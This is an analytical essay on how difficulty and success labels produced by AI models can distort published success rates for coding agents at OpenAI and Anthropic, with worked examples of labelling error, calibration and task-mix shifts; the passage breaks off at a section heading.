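# Circularity when AI systems grade the difficulty of tasks they solved

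## How a model's difficulty labels shape a reported success rate

AI companies test their models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems, and now also publish figures on how well the models handle real work. A typical report groups tasks by difficulty and gives the success rate for each group. The groups may have labels such as "routine" and "open-ended", or they may be ranges of the time a skilled person would need, such as two to four hours. Staff can't read hundreds of thousands of work sessions, so a language model does the sorting. Often a model also decides which tasks succeeded, and in some reports this model belongs to the same family as the one that did the work.

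A reported success rate can be circular when the model that attempted the tasks also grades their difficulty. A 40% success rate on hard tasks is informative only if "hard" is defined independently of how the model did on them. If the model's performance influences the difficulty labels, the reported rate partly reflects how the tasks were labeled.

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives success rates for its programming agent Claude Code (a model that can run commands and edit files over many steps) on trivial, routine, substantial and open-ended tasks. On the most open-ended tasks, the rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model judged which sessions had succeeded. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, a language model also sorted the tasks into the four classes.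 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, follows a similar procedure in *Research acceleration* (2026), with classes based on how long the tasks are estimated to take a human.

### From a delegated task to a published percentage

People first decide which tasks to give the model. An engineer might ask an agent to repair a button or to find out why a network slows down under load. The data leave out work that nobody delegates, so the tasks measured may differ a good deal from the tasks in people's jobs.

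A model, called the solver, then attempts the task. The transcript of its attempt contains the person's instructions, the solver's messages and commands, the errors it ran into, and any corrections the person made.

Next, a model or a person gives the task a difficulty label. The information available to this labeller varies between studies. In *BRIDGE* (2026), a study of how to predict human completion times, researchers gave two commercial models the task description, some background on where the task came from and a few reference points across the expected range of difficulty, then asked for a single number of minutes. The models did not see an attempt at the task. For *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*, Anthropic had Claude read 100,000 conversation transcripts, which included the finished work, and estimate how many hours a professional would have needed without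 AI.

The success label also comes from a model or a person, and the standards for it differ too. Anthropic's four-class figures count a session as successful if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, requires verifiable evidence such as passing tests or committed work. OpenAI leaves out sessions whose outcome its classifier found uncertain. This is sensible, but if hard tasks end ambiguously more often than easy ones, the hard classes lose more of their sessions, and those that remain may not be typical.

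Finally, the company calculates the success rate for each class by dividing the number of solved tasks with that label by the number of all tasks with that label. Some reports give a share instead. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of AI research and development AI performs. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that this index weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Overestimating a task's size gives it too much weight in a weighted share, while mislabelling a task in a success rate moves it from one class to another and changes the rates for both.

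### Circles and ordinary measurement problems

A success rate is circular when the solver's ability, or the outcome of its attempt, influences the difficulty labels. Many other factors can change the rate while ability stays the same. Pollsters and examiners have long dealt with these problems, which need different remedies from circularity.

The most obvious circularity arises when the labeller reads the transcript of the solver's attempt. Suppose the solver finds an obscure fault in four commands. The labeller sees a short, tidy session and may well conclude that the task was routine. If the solver had struggled for three hours and given up, the same task would have looked open-ended. This kind of error is outcome-dependent, meaning that the chance of a wrong label depends on whether the solver succeeded. The error can also go in the opposite direction, since a long and elaborate success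 may make a simple request look substantial. Replacing the labeller with a rival company's model or a person doesn't remove the problem, because anyone who reads the transcript learns how the task went.

It isn't clear how much a model's knowledge of its own attempt distorts its estimates, but *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) offers a little evidence. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5 and GPT-4o, estimated their own running time on six multi-step programming jobs, once before starting and once after finishing. On a refactoring job (restructuring old code), GPT-5's estimate went from 7 times the true duration beforehand to 28 times afterwards. On building a command-line tool, it went from 8 times the true duration to less than half of it. GPT-4o estimated about 30 seconds for jobs that had run for ten minutes. The estimates changed a lot once the work was done, and often got worse. They were about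 as accurate after failures as after successes, but this is weak evidence that outcomes don't bias difficulty labels much, because there were only twelve runs, all the failures came from GPT-4o, and the models were estimating their own running time rather than the time a person would need.

Hiding the attempt from the labeller prevents the outcome from influencing the difficulty label. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) argues for estimating difficulty before any rollout (one attempt by an agent), mainly to save computing costs, and this has the same effect. But the attempt often provides the best evidence of how hard the task was. "The export button isn't working" could describe five minutes of work or two days, and only somebody who has followed the fault into the code can tell which.

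*Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) describes an audit in which hiding information from the graders also removed evidence they needed. The researchers had used automatic rules to sort failed attempts into seven types of failure. To check the rules, they gave 150 failed attempts to three other models, after removing the outcome, the solver's identity, the automatic label and certain technical flags. At least two of the three models agreed on 88% of the attempts. But two of the seven types depended on the removed flags, and no model chose either of them, although the rules had put 45 of the 150 attempts there. For the other five types, the rules matched the majority in 77% of cases. Similarly, withholding the transcript from a model that labels difficulty prevents it from learning the result there, but also from learning about any hidden complication the transcript reveals.

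Circularity can also arise when the solver and the labeller are the same model or come from the same family, even if the labeller never reads a transcript. A model may judge a task's difficulty by how hard the task would be for a model like itself. In the extreme case, the labeller would label as "hard" exactly the tasks it couldn't do. The solver's success rate on hard tasks would then stay at 0% however capable both became, because each newly mastered task would leave the class. A weaker form of this tendency would hide part of the solver's progress.

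A model can also make the opposite mistake, calling a task routine because it doesn't grasp why the task is hard, and then failing at it. This lowers the success rate for routine tasks and makes the open-ended class look better than it should. The difficulty a task has for people can also differ from the difficulty it has for agents. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026), a guide to writing tests for agents that work through a text terminal, starts from what a human expert finds hard but notes that an interactive text menu, which is easy for a person, can stall an agent completely. It adds that the bar for a difficult task keeps rising as models improve. A rising bar is reasonable when the aim is to write a challenging test, but it defeats the purpose of a report meant to track progress over time.

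A shared family is a reason to check for this circle, and no proof of it. If a Claude model estimated human time from task descriptions alone, and its estimates agreed with measured human times, it would make no difference that Claude had also done the work. (The family connection matters in a separate way for the success label, since a judge may favour its own output.)

Changing the model that labels difficulty between two reports creates an ordinary measurement problem, which the company can address by running the old and new labellers on the same batch of old tasks and publishing both results. The change becomes circular only if the company upgrades the solver and labeller together, using its newest model for both, because each gain in ability may then also change how difficulty is judged.

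Changes in which tasks people delegate are also an ordinary problem, though they are easy to mistake for circularity because people do react to what the solver can do. The labels may all be correct while the mix of tasks within each class changes. Suppose the solver has a 35% success rate on 250 of 500 open-ended tasks and a 5% rate on the other 250, for an overall rate of 20%. Engineers learn to tell the two kinds apart, and next quarter they delegate 400 of the easier kind and 100 of the harder kind. The overall rate rises to 29%, even though the solver is the same and every label is correct. If the engineers instead became more ambitious and delegated 100 of the easier kind and 400 of the harder kind, the rate would fall to 11%.

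There is good evidence that the mix of tasks shifts. OpenAI says its researchers now delegate longer and higher-level tasks, and The Rundown AI points out that better choices about what to delegate could explain part of the rise in OpenAI's success rates. *Seven Months In* (2026) reports from Anthropic's data that debugging fell from 33% to 19% of Claude Code sessions over seven months, and Anthropic found Claude taking on more complex and more valuable tasks. Anthropic also reports that the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February, and suggests that this growth and a return from holiday hobby projects to office work may have altered its session statistics. In a note to its four-class chart, Anthropic warns that changes in workload can cause short-term fluctuations in the rates.

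How people choose tasks and work through them with a model could have a large effect on its reported success rate. When Anthropic plotted Claude Sonnet 4.5's success against estimated human time, the model succeeded half the time on tasks of about 3.5 hours through the API and about 19 hours on the Claude.ai chat site. People on the chat site can choose tasks they expect to go well, break them up and correct the model as it goes. This seems a more likely explanation for the gap than a fivefold difference in ability, since the model was the same.

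Results on a fixed benchmark can also depend on which tasks it contains. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, tracks the time horizon, meaning the human task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR (2026) says the trend is somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks. This sensitivity comes from sampling, because a model's success on a task doesn't change the human time recorded for it.

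### One thousand tasks, four sets of labels

A made-up example shows how much difficulty labels alone can change a reported success rate. People delegate 1,000 tasks. Half are routine, and the solver completes 80% of those, or 400. Half are open-ended, and it completes 20%, or 100. Every success label is correct, so only the difficulty labels can be wrong. The example compares three faulty difficulty labellers with a perfect one.

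The downgrading labeller marks 30% of the solved open-ended tasks as routine, because they look easy in hindsight. This removes 30 successes from the open-ended class, so its reported success rate is 70 out of 470. The upgrading labeller marks 20% of the solved routine tasks as open-ended, perhaps because the solver's thorough work makes them look substantial. This adds 80 successes to the open-ended class, so its reported success rate is 180 out of 580. The random labeller mislabels 20% of all tasks, whether or not they were solved. The open-ended class loses 100 of its own tasks, 20 of them solved, and gains 100 routine tasks, 80 of them solved.

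| Labeller | Tasks with the open-ended label | Solved | Open-ended success rate | Routine success rate | Labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 500 | 100 | 20.0% | 80.0% | 100% |
| Downgrading | 470 | 70 | 14.9% | 81.1% | 97% |
| Upgrading | 580 | 180 | 31.0% | 76.2% | 92% |
| Random | 500 | 160 | 32.0% | 68.0% | 80% |

Outcome-dependent error can push the open-ended rate in either direction. The most intuitive form of hindsight, in which solved tasks look easy, makes the solver look worse on open-ended work, which is the opposite of what someone who suspects a company of flattering itself might expect. The effect is stronger if failed tasks also look harder in hindsight. If a quarter of the failed routine tasks are also labeled open-ended, the open-ended rate drops to 70 out of 495, or 14.1%, and the routine rate rises to 85.1%.

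Random error does damage too, even though it has no connection with the outcome. It mixes the two classes and pulls their rates towards each other. With classes of equal size, the reported open-ended rate is

(1 − *e*) × (true open-ended rate) + *e* × (true routine rate),

where *e* is the share of labels that are wrong. Here that gives 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 80% = 32%. The distortion grows when open-ended tasks are scarce. Take 900 routine tasks and 100 open-ended ones, with the same success rates and the same 20% of random mistakes. The open-ended class now holds 80 of its own tasks, 16 of them solved, and 180 routine ones, 144 of them solved. The reported rate is 160 out of 260, or 61.5%, when the true rate is still 20%.

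The labeller's overall accuracy, the class sizes and the overall success rate are all weak checks on the open-ended success rate. The upgrading labeller gets 92% of its labels right and the random labeller 80%, yet their open-ended rates are about equally far off. The random labeller puts the correct 500 tasks in each class but still misses the open-ended rate by 12 points. The overall success rate is 50% under all four labellers.

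Reporting the share of completed tasks that were hard has the same weakness. Open-ended tasks make up 20% of the tasks the solver completed, but the reported share would be 14% with the downgrading labeller's labels and 36% with the upgrading labeller's.

Changing the labeller between reports can create a false trend or hide a real one. Suppose a company uses the downgrading labeller for its spring report and a newer model that upgrades for its autumn report. The reported open-ended success rate roughly doubles, from 14.9% to 31.0%, even though the solver is no better. Now suppose the company switches from the upgrading labeller to the downgrading one while the solver's true open-ended rate doubles from 20% to 40%. In spring the company reports 31.0%. In autumn the solver completes 200 of the 500 open-ended tasks, but the labeller moves 60 of those successes to the routine class, so the company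 reports 140 out of 440, or 31.8%. Readers would conclude that the solver had barely improved.

A labeller whose error rates stay the same distorts a trend much less than one whose error rates change, though it can still distort it. If a company knows its labeller's error rates for solved and failed tasks separately, it can calculate the true figures from the reported ones. It can measure those error rates using a sample of tasks labelled by people.

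### Ranking tasks correctly and timing them wrongly

When classes are time bands, meaning ranges of human time, the labeller has to estimate how many minutes or hours each task would take a person. Correlation describes how closely these estimates and the measured times rise and fall together. A rank correlation of 1 means that the estimates put the tasks in exactly the right order. Calibration describes how closely the estimates match the measured times on average. A labeller that doubled every task's time would have perfect correlation but poor calibration. Compression is a calibration failure in which the labeller overestimates short tasks and underestimates long ones, so the estimates cluster towards the middle.

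Five invented tasks show how far apart these properties can be:

| Time a person needs | Estimated human time | Estimate divided by true time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1 hour | 4 |
| 1 hour | 2 hours | 2 |
| 4 hours | 4 hours | 1 |
| 16 hours | 8 hours | 1/2 |
| 64 hours | 16 hours | 1/4 |

In this example, the model's time estimates rank the tasks correctly, and the middle estimate is right. The overestimates and underestimates also cancel, so the geometric mean of the ratio of estimated to true time is 1. A company that checked only the ranking and this mean would find nothing wrong. But its published success rate for 8-hour tasks would describe tasks that take a person 16 hours, and its rate for 1-hour tasks would describe tasks that take 15 minutes.

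Compression of this kind overstates a weak solver's ability and understates a strong one's. A model that can manage only the fifteen-minute task appears to handle an hour's work, and a later model that manages everything up to sixteen hours appears to stop at eight. The longest task within reach has grown 64-fold, but the labels show an eightfold increase. Here the bias understates progress even though the labeller never changed and had no information about which tasks the solver completed.

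A good prediction score doesn't rule any of this out. Researchers often grade predictions of success by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success is ranked above a randomly chosen failure. AUC depends only on the order of the predictions. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* used 415,470 attempts across 17 benchmarks and found that AUC can stay high even when the estimates of task difficulty are poor.

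Verbal and numbered difficulty classes have their own calibration problems. *QuantumBench* (2025), a set of questions on quantum science, had a version of GPT-5 rate each question's difficulty from 1 to 5, using the same criteria as human experts. The experts put most questions at levels 2 and 3, while the model spread its ratings about evenly over levels 2, 3 and 4. If a report used level 4 as its hard class, the model's labels would put many questions in that class that experts consider standard or easy, and a solver's success rate on "hard" questions would probably be too high.

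## OpenAI: research tasks sorted by estimated human time

In September and November 2026, OpenAI published success rates for its researchers' work with coding agents, with tasks grouped by estimated human time. The rates had risen both times. OpenAI also says its measurements show it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

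### Two posts with different definitions of success

For the September post, OpenAI used "an agentic classifier" to judge whether coding agents had succeeded in their sessions with its research staff, a group that includes managers and the people who build computing infrastructure. From January to July, success rates generally rose in several of the time bands.

OpenAI used only tasks for which it could find a ground truth outcome, meaning some evidence of how the work turned out, and dropped sessions whose outcome the classifier labeled uncertain. Its chart also omits any point with fewer than 50 sessions or fewer than 50 different users, which keeps a few heavy users from determining the success rate for a whole band. The remaining points can still be noisy. With 50 sessions and a true success rate of 50%, the measured rate would be off by more than 14 points about one time in twenty by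 chance alone. The minimums also leave gaps in months when few people delegated long tasks, so a band may appear in the chart only after delegating such tasks has become more common.

A task could count as a success in September even if a person had helped. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour band involved at least one human intervention, and OpenAI says that agents still need significant steering, especially on complex tasks. A count of interventions doesn't show how much people helped, because one intervention might be a one-line correction and another the idea that solved the problem.

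OpenAI followed up on November 18 with a post subtitled *The jagged frontier*. This time the headline figures covered tasks that agents completed without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimates for two time bands:

| Estimated human time | Unaided success, March | Unaided success, October |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
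| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI also broke down unaided success by type of work for the period from August 1 to October 18. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking for problems in training runs, the long computing jobs that produce a model. They succeeded at 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model and delivers its answers.

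The rates in the two posts aren't comparable. If more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in March needed help, the unaided rate of 13% would imply an overall success rate above 26%. A reader comparing the September chart with the November figures could mistake the stricter definition for a decline.

The definition also matters when people convert success rates into failure rates. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents fail 75% of complex inference coding tasks. But that figure counts every task except the unaided successes, so it would include tasks that an agent finished after a researcher stepped in. For somebody deciding whether to use an agent at all, the share completed with a little help may be more useful.

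### What the classifier may have known

An agentic classifier is presumably a model that can take several steps before judging, such as searching a code repository to see whether colleagues accepted the agent's change. This would be an advantage over a model that only reads the transcript, because an accepted change or a finished experiment is evidence from outside the conversation.

The phrase leaves unclear, though, which model did the classifying, whether that model belonged to the same family as the agents, and whether the time estimates came from the researcher's request or from the whole session. The last question matters most for circularity, because if the classifier estimated human time in the same pass in which it looked for the outcome, the errors in its estimates could depend on that outcome.

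OpenAI changed its method between the two posts. EconoTimes reports that it used "an updated methodology" to compare March with October. This probably means OpenAI applied the new method to both months. If so, the update can't explain the rise from 23% to 46%, although it is one more reason not to join the November figures to the September ones. If OpenAI instead labelled March with an old classifier and October with a new one, part of the rise could come from the switch.

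Even an unchanged classifier may label the same task differently over time, because the sessions it reads change. If a researcher makes the same request in March and in October, the October agent might plan at greater length, start several helper agents and run more tests. A classifier that treats the volume of work as a sign of difficulty would then estimate a longer human time for the October session, even though a person would need the same time for both.

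OpenAI calls its measurement efforts preliminary and says success rates on researchers' tasks may be more useful than simpler metrics but are complex to develop and validate. These warnings are fair, but readers can't tell from them how large the error is. A comparison with human labels on a sample of the same sessions would show that.

### How large the errors would have to be

We can roughly calculate from the November figures how large each kind of error would have to be to produce the whole rise by itself.

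In March, the unaided success rate was 23% for tasks in the two-to-four-hour band and 13% for those in the four-to-eight-hour band. The odds of success (successes divided by failures) fell from 0.30 to 0.15, so doubling the length of a task halved the odds. If the agents didn't improve at all, but by October the labeller gave every task twice the human time it would have given in March, the four-to-eight-hour band would contain what used to be two-to-four-hour tasks. Its success rate would then be 23%, compared with the 35% that OpenAI reported.

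If the odds of success keep halving with each doubling of task length, the labeller's estimates would have had to inflate 2.9-fold to raise the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks to 46%, and 3.6-fold to raise the rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks to 35%. These factors are approximate because the halving pattern is based on only two points. Models do misjudge durations by that much, but a constant error wouldn't create a trend. The error would have to grow about threefold in seven months, which seems unlikely unless OpenAI changed the labeller. If the estimates shrank instead, each band would contain longer tasks, and the agents' real improvement would be larger than reported.

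The effect of leaving out uncertain outcomes depends on how many sessions OpenAI dropped and how they ended. Suppose that the November rates follow the September rule and that the classifier found a fifth of sessions uncertain in both March and October. If all of those sessions failed, the true rates in the two-to-four-hour band would be 18% in March and 37% in October. Both are lower than reported, but the rate still doubles. The exclusions could account for the whole rise only if half of October's sessions were failures dropped as uncertain and none of March's were.

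A milder version is more plausible, because the share of sessions with no clear outcome may grow as researchers hand over more open-ended work. If hidden failures made up 5% of the sessions in March and 25% in October, the true rates would be about 22% and 35%, a rise of 13 points instead of the 23 OpenAI reported. If OpenAI published the share of uncertain sessions for each band and month, readers could calculate these limits.

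Researchers may also have learned which tasks to delegate. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI itself cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the figures don't isolate changes in capability. For the two published task types, the success rates were 79% for monitoring and 25% for inference code. At those rates, moving a tenth of the workload from inference code to monitoring would add 5.4 points to the overall success rate, even if the agents didn't change. Adding 23 points would require moving about 43% of the workload.

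OpenAI's September post gives some evidence of a shift in this direction. It sorted the output of OpenAI's agents by type of work, using a classification from the research group Epoch AI that divides AI research into six phases. Research and infrastructure code dominated in January. By August every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs. So agents were doing more monitoring, a kind of work at which they later had a high success rate. The chart counts tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, so it doesn't show how many monitoring tasks fell in each time band.

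The band assigned to a monitoring task also depends on how human time is defined. An engineer who watches a training run for an afternoon may spend four hours at the desk but only ten minutes working. If the labeller counts the whole afternoon, more monitoring will raise the success rate in the longer bands. If it counts only the hands-on minutes, these tasks will fall in a much shorter band and won't affect the 46% and 35%. Some of the successes may also be easy, because an agent that watches a healthy run and reports no problems has done what the researcher asked.

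Delegation can also lower the rates. If the higher-level tasks that researchers now hand over are harder than other tasks with the same estimated human time, the rates would understate any improvement in the agents.

The unaided rate also depends on when researchers choose to step in. Suppose agents complete 40% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, with or without help, in both March and October. If researchers intervene in two thirds of the successful sessions in March and one eighth in October, the unaided rate will rise from 13% to 35% even though the overall completion rate hasn't changed. Researchers may well intervene less when they have more sessions to watch. The Rundown AI reports that more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers now average daily peaks of at least four agents running at once.

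The rise could still reflect real improvement. If the agents needed the earlier help, withdrawing it would have turned successes into failures, so a steady completion rate would mean that they had become more independent. The reported improvement would be too large only if the help was unnecessary, because the agents would then already have been more independent in March than the 13% suggested.

None of these errors seems likely to account for the whole rise alone, but smaller errors in the same direction add up quickly. With the agents' ability fixed, inflating the time estimates by 40% would raise March's rate in the two-to-four-hour band from 23% to about 29.5%. Then moving a tenth of the workload from inference code to monitoring would raise it to about 35%. After that, leaving out 15% of the sessions, all of them failures, would raise it to 41%, not far from the 46% that OpenAI reported.

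No published evidence shows that the errors were this large or all upward. The agents have probably improved a good deal, since both bands rose and OpenAI's models improved on other measures in the same months. But the improvement could be much smaller or larger than the reported 23 points.

### Requests for more than a day of human work

OpenAI describes its method of estimating human time more fully in *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a paper on Codex, its agent for coding and other computer work. The share of active users in the paper's sample who made at least one request that would take an experienced person eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. For requests of an hour or more, the share rose from 35.4% to 70.2%.

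According to the paper's summary, the eight-hour share has grown nearly tenfold since the start of the year. The rise from 2.1% to 25.6% is about twelvefold, so the summary's figure presumably starts from a somewhat higher January share. The sample contains 0.1% of personal accounts, drawn at random from those whose owners let OpenAI train on their data. It excludes company accounts and OpenAI's own staff, and the data for February and March are partial.

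These percentages measure what people ask for. Someone who asks Codex to build a complete accounting system counts towards the 25.6% even if the agent stops after ten minutes without finishing. This figure is meant to capture changes in delegation, the same changes that make the success rates in the two research posts hard to interpret.

The labeller, a small OpenAI model called GPT-5-mini, estimated how many minutes of active work an experienced human would need to complete the user's request without AI. Its prompt limited the estimate to hands-on work, excluding waiting, approvals, builds and the AI's own running time, and specified zero for conversations with no substantive request.

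It is less clear how much of the agent's work GPT-5-mini was given. Johnston and colleagues say the method analyses the text of queries, but the prompt refers to a Codex conversation and to a transcript. If the transcript included the agent's replies, the estimates may have grown as newer agents did more in response to the same request. The paper doesn't calculate a success rate from these estimates, so the outcome of a task can't distort one, but it could distort the count of large requests.

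To check the estimates, Johnston and colleagues had GPT-5-mini predict human solving times for 1,000 random problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming website that records each problem's difficulty and how fast people solve it. The predictions had a correlation of 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest solvers and 0.69 with the site's difficulty score. GPT-5-mini generally predicted longer times than the fastest solvers needed, which Johnston and colleagues attribute partly to the comparison group being largely competitive programmers. They conclude that the model can distinguish simple tasks from complicated ones.

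That conclusion is reasonable, but the 25.6% depends on calibration as well as ranking. If GPT-5-mini's estimates were twice the true times, 25.6% would be the share of requests that take four hours or more. Codeforces problems are also a poor test for tasks of this length, because they are short, self-contained puzzles with precise statements, while a request for a day's work may be two vague sentences about a large existing program.

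Elsewhere in the same paper, Johnston and colleagues checked a classifier in a way that was much closer to its intended use. The classifier sorted Codex users into developers, general knowledge workers and personal users, and they compared its labels with the job titles of a small sample of employees. It put more than 90% of the engineers in the developer group and more than 90% of the sales staff among the knowledge workers. A similar check on the time estimates would compare them with the hours people recorded for real projects.

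The way the paper counts users creates a further problem, however accurate the labeller is on average. A person needs only one large request in a month to count, so the share of users who count rises when people send more requests, even if the requests don't get any larger. Suppose GPT-5-mini estimates more than eight hours for one request in every thousand, rightly or wrongly. Then 2.0% of users who send 20 requests a month will have at least one such request, as will 5.8% of those who send 60 and 26% of those who send 300.

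The example reproduces the published rise almost exactly, with no change in average request size. It requires a fifteenfold increase in requests per user, which is probably more than the typical personal user's increase between December and May. But even a threefold increase would nearly triple the share. The number of people using Codex each week also grew more than fivefold between January and June, so the May users are largely different people from the December ones.

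The share of all requests above eight hours would better measure how request size changes, because it doesn't automatically rise with the number of requests. Johnston and colleagues do chart such shares for May 2026, comparing early and late messages in a conversation. A user's first message was more than twice as likely as the fourth to ask for work that would take a person over an hour. People seem to start with the main job and then ask for refinements.

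This pattern also matters for the research posts, because a researcher who keeps a whole project in one session creates one long task, while one who opens a new session for each step creates several short ones. If working habits change, tasks can move between time bands even when the work and the labeller stay the same.

### OpenAI's case for publishing

OpenAI argues that the public can't debate the development of advanced AI without knowing how the most capable systems are speeding up research inside the companies that build them. It says it published its early results and methods to encourage other companies to do the same and help the field move towards shared standards. It also wants the law to require companies, including OpenAI, to publicly track how much AI is improving AI.

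The best argument for the success rates is that the tasks are real work that researchers wanted done, with half-finished code and unclear instructions. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, points out that benchmarks tend to favour clear-cut tasks because a program has to be able to judge the result. OpenAI's figures have a weaker form of the same bias, since they leave out tasks with no identifiable outcome, but they cover work that would never be included in a benchmark.

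The alternatives to a success rate are also worse in some respects. OpenAI notes that the amount of code its teams produce is easy to count but hard to interpret. Running time has the same weakness. In September, OpenAI reported that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, counting eight hours of running time as one agent-workday. Fortune (2026) described this as agents producing more than three days of research output for every day humans work, but an agent can run for eight hours and produce nothing useful. A success rate, even an imprecise one, gives readers some protection against this kind of misreading.

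Publication also lets outsiders compare the figures with other evidence. Naam, who praises OpenAI for setting the bar for transparency, used its data to estimate the length of task that its agents complete 80% of the time. His central estimate is about 12 minutes. He compared this with forecasts extrapolated from METR's time horizons, one of which gives 26.7 hours for September 2026, 133 times as long. When he matches the forecasts to the particular models in use, the gap falls to 33-fold.

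The estimated task length at which the success rate is 80% is sensitive to the labels. A line through the two October success rates, plotted at the geometric midpoints of their bands, reaches 80% at about 16 minutes. If the odds of success fell with task length as steeply as they did in March, the line would reach 80% at about 36 minutes. So a modest change in how the labeller sorts tasks between two neighbouring bands could double the estimate. If the labeller overestimates how long short tasks take, the true figure would be lower than estimated.

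The two sets of time estimates may also assume different people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour task is one that a new hire or a freelancer with little knowledge of the project could complete in two hours. OpenAI's September post refers only to "a human", and the Codex prompt specifies an experienced one. A repair that takes an experienced colleague half an hour could easily take a new hire half a day, so the estimates could differ eightfold even if both sides agreed about the task. This could explain much of a 33-fold gap, though probably not all of it. Naam's broader point, that agents do much worse on everyday research than the benchmark forecasts imply, is therefore more reliable than any of his ratios.

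## Anthropic: Claude rates the size, complexity and success of Claude's tasks

OpenAI's posts leave some doubt about which model sorted the tasks, but Anthropic is more open about this. In Anthropic's studies of real work, Claude attempts the tasks and then estimates how big or difficult they were. In the 2026 studies, Claude also judges whether the attempts succeeded.

### Success rates in four difficulty classes

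The most direct case is the four-class chart in *When AI builds itself*, which covers sessions by Anthropic's own staff. Open-ended tasks got the attention, but success rates rose in every class. *RSI Is the New AGI* gives approximate figures:

| Class | September 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | under 80% | about 90% |
| Routine | 65% | 90% |
| Substantial | under 40% | over 80% |
| Open-ended | under 20% | 76% |

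A footnote in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes what is probably an earlier version of the same measurement. Claude sorted each internal session into one of four complexity classes and determined whether the task succeeded. Between August and December 2025, the success rate in the hardest class doubled, and the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

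Anthropic describes open-ended problems as loosely specified ones, for which the engineer doesn't know in advance what a solution would be. This definition is sensible because it concerns the request, so a labeller could apply it before any work begins. It may be harder to apply after reading the finished session. In Anthropic's example of an open-ended task, a routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and nobody yet knew where the fault was. An engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the computing cluster. Claude tried one setting at a time, traced the crashes to a single debugging flag and confirmed a fix in about two hours, where a person would normally have needed two to three days. The finished transcript shows an orderly search and a small fix, which a labeller could easily mistake for routine work.

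Relabelling can raise the success rate of every class at once, even though a session that leaves one class has to enter another, so the rise in all four classes does not prove real improvement. Suppose the routine class holds 60 simple sessions, 48 of them solved, and 40 awkward ones, 18 of them solved. The open-ended class holds 100 sessions, 20 of them solved. If the labeller relabels the awkward sessions as open-ended, the routine success rate rises from 66% to 80% and the open-ended rate from 20% to 27%, while the overall rate stays at 43%. Doctors call this effect stage migration. When better scans move the sickest early-stage cancer patients into the late-stage group, survival improves in both groups even if nobody lives longer.

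Stage migration could explain part of Anthropic's rise but not most of it. In September, Claude solved fewer than 80% of even the trivial tasks. If its ability had stayed at that level, its success rate on open-ended tasks could reach 76% only if almost all of them were tasks it would earlier have rated trivial.

Outcome-dependent errors have no such ceiling, but they would have to be very large to explain the whole rise. Anthropic's figures imply a success rate of 26% on open-ended work in November. For that to become 76% without any improvement by Claude, the labeller would have to move 66 of every 74 failed open-ended sessions into easier classes. Alternatively, it could move about 208 solved sessions, and no failures, from the easier classes into the open-ended class for every 100 sessions already there. This is more plausible if open-ended work is rare. If there were 1,900 other sessions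 for every 100 open-ended ones, and two thirds of them were solved, the labeller would have to upgrade about one solved session in six. But it would also have to leave every failure in place, and this bias would have to have developed within six months. Claude probably did get much better at open-ended work, although the true gain could be well below or above 50 points.

The gap in success rate between trivial and open-ended tasks also shrank, from about 60 points to about 14. Claude may now be nearly as reliable on open-ended tasks as on trivial ones. The gap would also have narrowed if the labels had become worse at separating hard tasks from easy ones, but then the success rate on trivial tasks would have fallen, and it rose.

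The success labels depend on how closely engineers check Claude's work. Anthropic supports the chart by pointing out that its staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude less and less often, but this isn't separate evidence, because the judge counts a session as successful only if it needed no corrections. Engineers who trusted Claude more and checked it less would lower the correction rate and raise the success rate together. Anthropic's data on Claude Code users in general are somewhat reassuring. New users let Claude act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience do so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupt Claude more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, so they seem to be still supervising it, but in a different way.

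Anthropic checked a Claude judge for bias in a different test. Its researchers found 129 moments when a person took an unproductive detour in a session. They gave Claude models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which was also given the session's outcome, then chose between the model's suggestion and the person's. It chose Opus 4.5's suggestion 51% of the time and the later Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. For another 127 moments, when the person's choice had been strong, the judge chose the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

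So the judge doesn't always prefer Claude. But it was given the outcome of each session, which probably made a strong human choice easy to recognise, and the check could miss a milder bias. A comparable test of the four-class chart would give the judge sessions that staff know failed and count how many it rates as successful.

One measurement in the same post doesn't depend on a difficulty label or a judge. Anthropic asks each new Claude model to make a fixed piece of training code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns that the size of the speedup depends on how much the starting code can be improved. The comparison between models is still fair because they all start from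 the same code, and it is strong evidence of a large, real improvement in at least one kind of engineering.

### Complexity on a scale of one to five

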